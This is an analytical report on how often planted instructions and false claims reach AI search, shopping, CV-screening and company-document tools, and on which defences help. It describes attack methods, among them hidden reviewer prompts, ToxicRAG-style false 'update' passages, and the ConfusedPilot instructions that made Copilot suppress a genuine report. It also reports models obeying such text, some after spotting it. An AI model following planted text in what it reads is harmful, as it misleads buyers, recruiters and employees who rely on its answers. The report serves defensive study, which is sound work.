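Researchers who look for planted instructions on real websites disagree about how much those instructions matter. In March 2026, Unit 42 wrote that this method was "being actively weaponized" and listed 22 techniques attackers use to build their instructions. A month later, security staff at Google published a scan of the web that found mostly pranks, experiments and simple self-promotion. Khodayari and colleagues, who made a much more detailed count, think the instructions deserve attention but are "not yet a dominant threat".

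Unit 42 and Google disagree less than they seem to. Unit 42 describes kinds of attack but, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, doesn't estimate how common they are on the public web. It also concedes that most real cases before its own had little impact. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, while Google makes some of the tools at risk and has a reason to play it down.

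### About eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues searched roughly half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. Such phrases also appear in tutorials and news stories about the attacks, so two reviewers checked the matches, handling similar ones in groups. Fewer than half of the matches in the archive were real, which left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search services that scan servers connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

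Only the archive can give a rate. The researchers queried Censys and Shodan for the phrases themselves, so there is no total number of pages to divide by. For the archive, the rate is

9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

or about 8 pages in a million. Counted by website, it is 285 out of 24.8 million, or about 11 in a million. An AI tool that read ten random pages for every question would come across a planted instruction about once in 12,000 questions.

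AI tools don't choose pages at random. The researchers found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites and the highest concentration on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million, which a search engine may be less likely to return. But shopping sites and job boards had higher rates even among some of the more popular sites, and a buyer's or recruiter's tool might well read those pages.

The instructions are also very repetitive. Grouped by wording, they form 363 templates, and 54 of those account for 95% of all instances. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is an instruction for an AI system to drop its task and produce random numbers. A few large sites inflate some of the totals. One template, for example, appears on 1,463 pages but only two sites.

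Of the pages with an old copy in the Internet Archive, 66% already had a planted instruction a year earlier. The researchers started with pages that still had an instruction and looked backwards, so this figure doesn't show that most planted instructions last a year. In January 2026 they revisited the pages that had instructions in ordinary page elements, and about a third of those instructions no longer appeared. Some had been in job adverts that had since closed.

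### Few of them promote anything

| Aim | Planted instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce junk | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote something or improve its reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
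| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions have several aims, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

Many of the instructions to AI systems on web pages come from site owners who don't want companies to copy their pages. A photographer who tells AI systems not to reuse her biography, for example, isn't trying to mislead a buyer. Counting her instruction as an attack makes content poisoning look more common than it is.

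Firm X belongs in the promotion row, which covers about 10% of the total. The row includes 1,040 instructions that promote a product or other content, from just 35 sites. Another 502, on 85 sites, call for a positive review, and 48 promote a job candidate. More than a third of the row comes from the single site that told AI systems to distrust every other source. The row's instructions appear on 1,257 pages. Even if all those pages had come from the archive, the rate would be about one page in a million.

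### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow the collected instructions. They chose 100 different instructions at random, each with its page, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in each of four formats. The researchers read the answers from all 5,200 trials.

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
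|---|---|---|
| Plain text of the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The server's full response, including technical headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8% of plain-text trials. Rates for the other groups, which included commercial models such as GPT, ranged from 2.4% to 3.4% on the same format. Across all four formats, models followed the instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

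The researchers think the page's structure helps models resist hidden instructions because it contains clues that a line is hidden, such as its styling or its place in a comment, which plain text removes. They also warn that some models couldn't handle the long HTML pages and failed before they could obey anything. But these failures explain little of the gap. Excluding the failed trials raises the HTML rate from 1.1% to only about 1.4% (1.1 / 0.797). The snapshots seldom caused failures, yet models still obeyed hidden instructions in them far less often than in plain text.

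The plain-text rate may understate the risk from instructions that do reach a model. Just over half of the 15,387 instructions were in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends before the page and that are not part of its text. If some of the 100 sampled instructions were in headers, the models reading plain text never received them.

When the models obeyed an instruction, they often did something trivial, such as answering in German. Most instructions in the collection have nothing to do with promotion, so the trials don't measure how often a line praising Firm X would change a shortlist. The researchers also tested models on a single summarising task, without the search systems and safeguards of a finished product.

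Commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials, and small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway.

Khodayari and colleagues argue that even a low success rate matters if many AI tools read the same page. At a 1.6% success rate, a page that a thousand tools read would mislead about 16 of them. The concern is reasonable for popular pages, but most of the pages the researchers found are not on popular sites.

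### Google's 32% rise

Google's report, *AI threats in the wild* (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026), also used Common Crawl. The team searched for known attack phrases, used the Gemini model to assess whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the remaining cases by hand. They too found that most matches were teaching material or articles about the attacks.

They sorted the rest into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and malicious instructions. One site was designed to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. The malicious instructions were meant to steal data or delete a user's files, and most looked like experiments by individual website owners.

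Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in Google's malicious category rose by 32%. Google lists search promotion separately, so this figure doesn't show that companies like Firm X became more active. Google also gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Khodayari and colleagues cite the increase as a sign that planted instructions in general may have become more common since their own scan, but the figure doesn't support such a broad conclusion.

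Google's scan found at least one promotional instruction that seemed to come from an automated SEO program, which matters to marketers because such a program could put the same kind of text on many sites with little effort. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI tools have become more useful targets and attackers can automate their work. However, the scan itself found little sophistication.

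### What a search for commands can't find

Both scans began by searching for phrases that give an AI system an order. Firm X's review with the invented award contains no such phrase, so neither scan could have found it. Agreement between the two scans doesn't make it less likely that they missed such content, because they used the same method and the same archive.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound for explicit text instructions. It may miss instructions in other languages or unfamiliar wording, and it can't include text inside images or pages that a site shows only to AI visitors. Common Crawl also omits most social media. Microsoft traced memory requests in "Summarize with AI" links to 31 companies, and the scans would probably miss those requests too, because they don't need to override anything.

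The scans count planted instructions but not false claims. This gap is serious because planted instructions seem to be the weaker method: in experiments that compared the two, false claims usually changed recommendations more. Counting false claims would be much harder, because somebody would have to check whether each statement is true. A business that sees a low rate of planted instructions therefore learns almost nothing about how many of the reviews its AI tool reads are false.

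### Hidden requests to reviewers

People have more reason to plant text when they know an AI tool may judge their own work. Their document also doesn't have to appear in search results, because someone else gives it to the tool.

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden requests for favourable reviews in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post drafts before publication. The requests targeted the chatbots that some reviewers use instead of reading papers closely. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) searched for the wording and found 18 such papers. Ten asked only for a positive review, and three gave the AI a detailed outline of which strengths to praise and which harmless weaknesses to mention. Several of the requests were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

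Eighteen papers is a tiny number for such a large site, but Lin considers it a lower bound because his search could find only papers that still contained the request. An author could have included it in the private copy sent to a conference and removed it before posting the paper publicly.

Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because all the requests he found helped the author. A neutral trap would be a request that exposes the reviewer without helping the author, such as one for a review of a completely different paper.

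The evidence on whether these requests work is mixed. Lin cites experiments in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in his own test, hidden requests had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative or critical review. This suggests that buyers could protect themselves by asking an AI tool for a supplier's weaknesses as well as for a recommendation, though Lin did not test shopping advice.

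### One CV in a hundred

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count outside the open web. It covers 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, some dating back to 2019. The study's detector first finds text that a person can't see, such as tiny letters or letters in the background colour, then uses GPT-5 to judge whether that text is an attempt to influence screening or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

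The researchers describe this as a conservative lower bound, but the evidence for that is thin. They ran a second detector on 62,029 of the CVs and checked samples by hand. All 100 sampled CVs that both detectors had flagged were genuine cases, but only 60 of the 100 flagged by the main detector alone. The main detector's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore

(517 × 1.00 + 276 × 0.60) / 793 ≈ 86%

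where 517 is the number that both detectors flagged and 276 the number that only the main one flagged. Applied to all 2,030 CVs, this leaves about 1,750, or 0.9%. The detector must also have missed some cases. The researchers found none in 100 CVs that both detectors had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%. The true share could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

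Most of the hidden text contained no instruction. In 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged documents in the two sets of CVs, the hidden text was only content such as lists of skills or invented experience. Those shares imply that roughly 140 CVs contained an instruction, or 7 in 10,000. That is still about 90 times the rate for web pages, which fits the idea that people hide instructions more often when they expect to gain directly.

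Searching for commands can also miss much of the hidden text in CVs. The researchers tested three existing detectors for planted instructions on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 had confirmed hidden text. One detector found 7 of the 100 and another found 5. The third found 87, but it flagged so many ordinary CVs that fewer than 1% of its flags were correct. Even the new detector catches only hidden text, so it can't catch an applicant who lies about a job in visible text.

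Job applicants hid keywords in their CVs before employers used AI to screen them. From 2019 to 2023, when many employers still used simple keyword searches, between 0.6% and 0.8% of the CVs in the longer-running set contained hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about the trick caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. In the other set, the estimated number of CVs with hidden text kept growing because more people were applying.

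The study counts attempts but doesn't show how many applicants got an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites experiments in which planted self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it. The benefit collapsed once the practice became widespread. Firm X and supplier B face a similar problem, since their campaigns cancel out when both poison content.

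### The hot-dog champion

The scans and CV counts show what people plant, but finding out what reaches users requires a test on a live product. For one such test in February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The article cited a nonexistent championship and listed both invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

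Within a day, Google's Gemini, the AI summaries in Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain writes that other people are using the trick too.

Germain deliberately steered the tools with a planted claim. He invented the championship himself, so the tools could hardly have learned of it anywhere else. His article also had to get past a real search system, which most laboratory tests leave out. A month later, the insider in the Chinese wristband broadcast did the same thing with more than 20 articles, compared with Germain's one.

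Germain chose an easy subject, though. Probably nobody else had ranked technology journalists by their hot-dog eating, so there was very little to compare with his page. A search for invoicing software would find suppliers, review sites and magazines with years of articles. The test shows that one page can be enough to steer an answer when nobody else has written about the question, but it can't show how often this would work in a crowded market.

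Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT later stopped giving the false answer. Google's AI summary mentioned a misinformation case about a hot-dog-eating reporter. The companies may have fixed something, but a simpler possible explanation is that news sites had by then published articles explaining the hoax, so a search on the subject would also return those. News sites are unlikely to publish similar corrections about Firm X's false award.

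The marketing agency Fractl reports a more commercial version of the test, in which AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, according to ConsumerAffairs. That figure is the highest result and doesn't show the average, and Fractl is in a business that benefits from such findings. The researchers also found that about half of the recommended brands changed when they asked the same question twice.

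### Fake shops in shopping advice

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about buying from each of 151 brands. The Verge reported the results in November. The tools gave 6,795 answers, which works out to three for each combination of tool, brand and question.

About 9% of the answers showed at least one site that Podqi considered risky. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that the rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the user. So roughly 5% of all answers presented a risky site as a place to shop (0.09 × 0.57).

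Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that asking about a brand's regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers, including for about 40 brands that have no local shop. Simply asking where to buy produced one in 6% of answers, and only one of those 82 answers contained a warning. In one answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT warned about cheap copies and then cited a dead website as a source.

Podqi checked 4,437 web domains and marked 718 as risky, of which 351 were fraudulent and 367 were inactive, according to Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns*. The inactive domains are a risk only because somebody could buy the addresses and open fake shops there. Podqi chose the brands in advance and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the rates don't apply to shopping questions in general.

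The study shows that AI tools choose some bad sources, but not that anyone steered them. Fraudsters were copying well-known shops before these tools existed, and the features that make a copy convincing to shoppers may also lead a model to recommend it. To show deliberate steering, Podqi would have needed to find text aimed at AI tools, or to show that a recommendation depended on something the site's owner had published to influence them. The inactive sites, which make up half the list, seem to have been recommended simply because the tools didn't check whether the pages still worked.

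Another case is harder to classify. After the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley stopped operating as an independent business, scammers built copies of its website, and some appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that researchers suspect "AI poisoning". The scammers clearly meant to deceive shoppers, but it is not confirmed that they also wrote their pages to influence AI tools.

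Whether a shopper lost money because of a fake shop or a false review on a genuine forum matters mainly to the company that has to fix the problem. Checking a domain's age and whether it belongs to the brand would catch many fake shops, but it wouldn't stop the false review.

### Surviving a live search

A poisoned page has to pass several stages before it can change an answer:

P(answer changes) = P(search returns the page) × P(text reaches the model) × P(model acts on it)

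Each probability assumes that the page passed the stage before it. Most laboratory tests measure only the last probability, because the researchers give the poisoned page directly to the model. In FORGE, for example, when three of the top ten results were altered, six models recommended a fake digital product in 36% of cases on average. Suppose Firm X could get three such pages into the top ten in one search out of ten, and that their text always reached the model. Its overall success rate would be 0.10 × 0.36, or 3.6%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the FORGE results can't be used to estimate the real one.

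The first stage may have two steps, because many search systems quickly collect a large set of candidates and then use a second model, called a reranker, to compare each one more carefully with the question. A page stuffed with phrases buyers are likely to search for might pass the first step but fail the second. A reranker scores pages mainly on whether they answer the question, so a well-written false review could pass both. Tests that skip the search, which *SAGEO Arena* criticises, can't show how often pages pass or fail in these ways.

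The second stage probably removes many of the planted instructions that researchers have found. About 70% of those that Khodayari and colleagues counted were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, comments and descriptions meant for software. A tool that extracts only the main text will drop most of these, as Saxton's did with an instruction in a comment. But any working extractor will keep a false claim in the middle of an ordinary review, because the claim is part of the main text.

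Germain's article and the wristband campaign did get through all the stages, but almost nobody else had written about their subjects. Real markets also include subjects with little coverage. A buyer who asks for the best invoicing software will get pages from dozens of established sites, but one who asks for a small-town bookkeeper who works with dentists may get only two or three relevant pages, all of which Firm X could have written.

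## Whether a company's own documents are safer than the open web

A company's knowledge base can contain as little about a given question as the web does about a small-town bookkeeper. It may hold thousands of documents, but perhaps only three discuss which invoicing supplier to use, so adding a fourth could change the AI's answer.

The main argument that internal documents are safer is that most outsiders can't add to them. Anyone can publish a forum review, but a company's knowledge base normally accepts files only from people with accounts. It also usually records who added each file, and an employee who plants a false report can lose their job.

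The counterargument is that permissions determine who may read or edit a file, not whether its contents are true. The model also can't check company facts against its training data, because that data doesn't include the firm's travel policy or its list of approved suppliers. Internal questions may therefore resemble questions about unfamiliar markets, where FORGE's fake brands did best.

### How outsiders' text gets into company files

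An internal document is not necessarily one that an employee wrote. Outsiders' text can reach a company's AI tool in several ways without anyone breaking in:

| Route | How the text gets in | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The tool searches staff mailboxes, including messages from strangers | A summary of dealings with a supplier |
| Support tickets | The help desk saves customers' messages | A report on common complaints |
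| CVs | The recruitment system files each application | A shortlist of candidates |
| Supplier files | Staff save quotes and brochures in a shared folder | A comparison of suppliers |
| Synchronised web pages | A program copies chosen pages at intervals | A summary of the market |
| Earlier AI answers | An employee pastes an answer into a new document | Later answers on the same subject |

Microsoft gives the example of a business website whose hidden text leads an AI tool to skip an audit of that business. It says an AI tool is more useful when it can draw on a company's documents, but any untrusted document among them gives an attacker a way to manipulate the tool.

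Some companies also fill their knowledge bases automatically. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that collect text from forums, code repositories and social media to stay up to date. An attacker can post text on one of those sites and wait for the system to collect it. Such a knowledge base is partly a copy of the open web, possibly without a search engine's spam controls.

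Firm X could use the supplier route by sending a quote with a brochure that mentions its invented award. Someone in purchasing saves both to the shared folder. Months later, a colleague asks the internal tool to compare invoicing suppliers, and the brochure comes up as a company document.

### The two conditions in PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) is the best-known test of a poisoned document store. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as Apple's Tim Cook for a question about who runs OpenAI. In the basic version, the attacker can add a few texts to the store but can't read it, query the model or find out how the system retrieves passages.

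A planted text P has to meet two conditions. If D is the original store, Γ the set of planted texts and E the k passages that the system retrieves, then:

- **Retrieval condition:** P ∈ E(Q; D ∪ Γ), meaning that P is among the passages retrieved for the question.
- **Generation condition:** LLM(Q; P) = R, meaning that the model gives the false answer when P is its only source.

In real use, a poisoned text will usually be one of several passages in the model's context. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that produces the attacker's answer when it is the only passage is also more likely to do so among others.

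The conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question will match it very well but gives the model nothing to believe. The researchers therefore built each planted text from two parts, one to match the question and one of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that stated the false answer as fact. In the basic version, the matching part was simply the question. They also tested each part separately on a store of Wikipedia passages, with five planted texts per question and five places in the context:

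| Planted text | Share of the five places it took | Model gave the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The middle row matters most for ordinary businesses. A short false statement, with nothing added to help retrieval, succeeded in 69% of cases. On two other stores, the statement alone succeeded in 57% and 100% of cases. Someone at Firm X with no technical skill might therefore often succeed just by writing a clear lie on the right subject.

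The main results cover 100 questions for each store, again with five planted texts per question:

| Store | Genuine passages | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

The researchers counted a success when the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply. This can overcount successes. When they read the replies themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 on the first store fell from 97% to 92%. Both models date from 2023. Each question also had one correct answer, so the results don't directly measure how often planted texts would change a recommendation.

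### How five documents fill the context

Five texts among millions sounds like too few to matter, but a planted text competes only with passages that closely match the question. Suppose an employee asks which invoicing supplier the company has approved, and the system retrieves the top five passages. These scores are invented:

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
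| Planted text 2 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Planted text 3 | 0.93 | 3 |
| Planted text 4 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Planted text 5 | 0.91 | 5 |
| Purchasing team's approved list | 0.88 | 6 |
| Minutes of the meeting that chose supplier B | 0.84 | 7 |
| Supplier B's contract | 0.82 | 8 |

The model receives five passages that name Firm X and none that name supplier B. Adding another ten million passages about holidays and fire drills to the store would not change the result, because those would all score below 0.88. This is probably why Zou and colleagues got similar success rates, from 94% to 100%, when they repeated the test with PaLM 2 on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

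Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones. If N planted texts outrank everything else, their share of the k places is

min(N, k) / k

Five planted texts can make up all of the results when a system retrieves 5 texts, half when it retrieves 10 and 10% when it retrieves 50. Zou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often once the system retrieved more texts than had been planted.

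Diluting the planted texts with more passages doesn't solve the problem, though. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 retrieved passages and GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The five planted texts made up at most a tenth of the passages, but the model still gave the false answer to 67%, 87% and 64% of questions on the three question sets. Its rate of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%.

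A small document store has few genuine passages to dilute planted ones. If it holds five planted texts about invoicing suppliers and only three genuine passages on the subject, retrieving more passages would mostly bring in documents about something else. The planted texts would still outnumber the relevant genuine ones.

### When the attacker can plant only one document

An outsider might get one brochure into a shared folder but would struggle to get five in. Later researchers therefore limited the attacker to a single text per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that works within this limit, and reported that it outperformed earlier attacks on several question sets.

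Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, went further with the idea that a false answer can pass as an update. Their planted passage concedes that the accepted answer used to be right, describes invented events that changed it, and names several authorities that supposedly agree. They tested it on four small open-weights models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen:

| Question set | Genuine passages in the store | Success across the four models |
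|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% |

These stores are tiny because the researchers kept only the genuine passages linked to their 100 test questions. They also added all 100 planted passages at once, so nearly half of the smallest store was false (100 of roughly 220). The rates therefore can't be applied to a store with millions of passages. A team's shared folder may well be closer to this size, although one planted brochure would make up a much smaller share of it. Success was lower in the larger stores, but the questions differed too, so size may not be the reason.

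### When the attacker doesn't know the question

PoisonedRAG and ToxicRAG both assume the attacker knows the target question. Firm X can guess that somebody will ask about invoicing suppliers, but not how they will phrase the question.

Rewording the question weakens these attacks, though studies disagree about how much. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their questions, the success rate fell only from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79% on their three stores. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a slight rewording can halve the effectiveness of existing attacks. The two studies tested different attacks in different set-ups, so both results may be right.

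Hu and colleagues also point out that earlier tests mostly used very short documents, whereas real systems split long documents into chunks and retrieve each chunk separately. If a planted text sits in the middle of a long supplier guide, the split may separate the part that matches the question from the part that contains the false claim. The system may then retrieve the harmless matching part but not the false claim, which ranks too low. Existing attacks were far less effective in tests with chunking, which suggests that the success rates above 90% overstate the danger to a company with long documents.

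But attackers can adapt. Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted text that survives splitting and rewording. Their method was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at planting a false fact, and up to six times as effective at shifting an opinion. The result on opinions is probably more relevant to supplier recommendations, which seldom have a single right answer.

MIRAGE does not require the attacker to know the question. The attacker starts with a genuine document, generates many questions that different kinds of people might ask about it, and rewrites the document so that it ranks well for those questions and misleads the model. Chen, He and colleagues tested this single document on real questions that were not used to write it. They used collections of long documents on biomedicine, finance and world events, with three retrieval systems and three language models,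 and report that MIRAGE outperformed earlier attacks. An outsider who knows roughly what a company's staff care about may therefore not need to know the exact wording of their questions.

Some newer attacks also get past filters designed to catch planted documents. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that one simple filter cut the success of earlier attacks to below 12%, but the paper's own attack often escaped detection. Averaged over the defences tested, it succeeded in 61.8% of cases with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5, so newer models are vulnerable too. The attack planted ten documents per question in a store of more than five million.

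In all of these studies, the researchers planted the text in the store themselves. The results suggest that a company gets much of its protection from keeping such text out, and can't count on the model to detect it later. A knowledge base that only a few trusted people can edit is probably much safer than the web, but one that takes in every email, ticket and supplier file may not be.

### ConfusedPilot and the false sales report

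*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product that answers questions from a company's files. The researchers invented a company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional manager, writes a report that sales are up and the company should expand. Eve, who works under her, adds a false report that sales have collapsed and the company should close its operations in the region. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

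The false report alone didn't work, because Copilot presented both sets of figures with a link to each report, so Bob could see the conflict and look into it. Eve then added an instruction to give her report priority over all others, and Copilot stopped mentioning Alice's report. A further instruction made Copilot leave out the link to Eve's report as well. When Eve marked her report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer the question, even though Alice's report was still available.

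This differs from the experiments with web pages, where false claims usually changed recommendations more than instructions did. ConfusedPilot is an older test with no attack success rate, and Copilot may respond differently now. But the failed attempt suggests one way a false claim can be weaker inside a company. If the true document is also in the context, the tool may show both. Zou and colleagues avoided this by crowding out the true passages, and Lu and colleagues avoided it by including a reason to think the true answer was out of date.

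Permissions gave little protection. Eve didn't need access to the other documents Copilot read for Bob, as long as Bob and Copilot could read hers. In one test with 500 genuine documents on the subject and five planted ones, Copilot's answer changed after 336 seconds when the attacker could open all 500 genuine documents, and after 587 seconds when the attacker could open only half of them.

The researchers also reported that a document could affect answers after somebody had deleted it. Copilot searched an index of the company's files that it refreshed at intervals, so for a while the index still included the deleted text. They measured how long this lasted:

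| Change to the files | Average time Copilot kept using the old text |
|---|---|
| Deleted the false report | 42 seconds |
| Removed the false text but kept the file | 74 seconds |
| Deleted a genuine report | 164 seconds |
| Removed genuine text but kept the file | 183 seconds |

The effect lasts about three minutes at most. Bob would have to ask during that time, and he would get a link that no longer worked. The larger danger is that he copies the answer into a planning document. Copilot can retrieve that document later, so the false figures could outlast Eve's report and appear under Bob's name.

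### What Microsoft has changed since

Microsoft has added several protections, though it isn't clear that any of them was a response to ConfusedPilot. It announced two of the main ones in March 2024, five months before the study (Zarfati, 2024): Prompt Shields, which detects planted instructions, and Spotlighting, which helps a model tell outside text from its own instructions. Both were for developers who build AI tools on Microsoft's services. In 2025, Microsoft announced Spotlighting as part of Prompt Shields.

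By July 2025, Microsoft (2025) was describing several layers of defence, including those two, controls on which data a tool can reach, requests for the user's consent, and automatic blocks on known ways of sending data out. It advises developers to assume that planted instructions will get in and to design systems that contain the damage.

These measures would probably make Eve's instructions less likely to work today. They would do much less to stop a false report that contains no instructions. Blocking outgoing data doesn't help when the false answer goes to Bob and never leaves the company.

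### Steered answers and stolen data

The attacks on document stores described above were all experiments on public question sets or an invented company, so none is a confirmed case of someone steering a summary or recommendation inside a real business. The closest evidence from real use is the hidden text in about 1% of CVs, which shows that people have tried this but not whether it worked.

This doesn't mean such cases are rare. An employee who received a steered answer would probably have no reason to report it, and a firm that later discovered the problem might prefer not to publicise it.

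Reports of data leaks are easier to find. The best known is about EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Copilot send out a company's information. Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at Aim Security discovered it, and that Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and no customers were affected. EchoLeak supports one part of the argument about internal documents, because it shows that an outsider's email can reach a company's AI tool and influence what it does. But an EchoLeak attack would steal data, which a company can look for in its outgoing traffic and stop by blocking the route. A steered summary leaves nothing unusual in that traffic.

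Other failures involve no attacker. Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* describes a bug that let Copilot Chat return content from emails labelled confidential in users' drafts and sent folders. Microsoft said it had fixed the bug. The bug affected which emails Copilot could use, and nobody had planted anything in them. A company that counts this bug or EchoLeak as evidence of content poisoning will overestimate how often people are known to have manipulated its AI's answers.

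### Old and mistaken documents

An internal tool can give an employee a wrong answer even when nobody has tampered with the company's documents. Suppose a company raises its daily travel allowance from £60 to £75 but leaves the old policy in the shared folder, and the old wording matches an employee's question more closely than the new wording does. Similarity scores don't reflect which policy is in force, so the tool may retrieve the old one and answer £60. An unapproved draft or a price list with a typing error can also lead to wrong answers.

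The delay that RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured explains only a small part of this. Copilot's answers reflected changes within minutes, while an old policy can stay in a folder for years because nobody deletes it. The researchers explain the delay as a compromise, because rebuilding the index after every edit would slow down answers and use more computing power. They consider a short delay acceptable for documents that aren't very sensitive, or where staff treat the tool's answers only as advice.

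False updates are also harder to spot in company documents because companies often make genuine changes to their suppliers, prices and policies. A statement that an old answer no longer applies would look suspicious in an encyclopedia article about a film's cast. But if Firm X's brochure says that supplier B has stopped serving small firms, the claim may not stand out to either the model or the employee.

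A reader can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether someone planted the text behind it, so somebody has to open the source and check who wrote it, when, and whether it was true at the time. An old travel policy will usually pass that check, since the allowance was £60 when the company wrote it. Eve's report would fail because its figures were never correct. The check is harder when an employee has pasted an AI answer into a new file, because the file's history shows only who saved the text, not where the tool found it.

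## Which defences work and what each costs

Opening a source and checking who wrote it works well for one doubtful answer, but nobody can do it for every page an AI tool reads. Developers and firms therefore add defences at several points between the page and the reader. Most target planted instructions, and few do much about false claims stated openly, which changed recommendations more than planted instructions did in most experiments.

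| Defence | Effect on planted instructions | Effect on planted claims | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing text people can't see | Removes hidden ones | Removes hidden ones | Slower extraction, some useful text lost |
| Ranking pages by publisher | Probably small | Small | Good forum posts sink |
| Filtering suspicious passages | Depends on the filter | Good against crude attacks | Genuine passages lost |
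| Training the model | Large | None intended | Developer's effort, some excess suspicion |
| Marking fetched text as data | Some | None | Small |
| Telling the model to be sceptical | Not part of FORGE's test | Often made things worse | More fakes recommended |
| Checking the answer for consensus | Not part of FORGE's test | Large | Most good recommendations lost |
| Edit rights and approved sources | Keep out most outsiders | Keep out most outsiders | Staff time, fewer sources |

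### Removing text that people can't see

An extractor could use a page's styling to work out what a browser would show, then drop any text that a person couldn't see. For coloured text, it could calculate the contrast ratio that web designers use to check whether text is readable:

contrast = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Black on white scores 1.05 / 0.05 = 21, and white on white scores 1. The extractor would need separate checks for tiny, transparent or covered text.

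This defence works on hidden claims as well as hidden instructions, because it doesn't depend on what the text means. It has no effect on Firm X's review, because the review is visible to anyone. Firm X could also evade it by writing its note in a very pale grey that scores just above the limit. A higher limit would catch the note but might also delete genuine small print. Some hidden text is harmless. In the study of CVs, about one in seven of the main detector's flags was wrong.

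Another option is to give the model a snapshot that preserves the page's structure instead of plain text. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions about a quarter as often when they read the snapshot. Their test did not cover false claims. A snapshot usually takes up more of the context, so each answer costs more.

### Ranking pages by who published them

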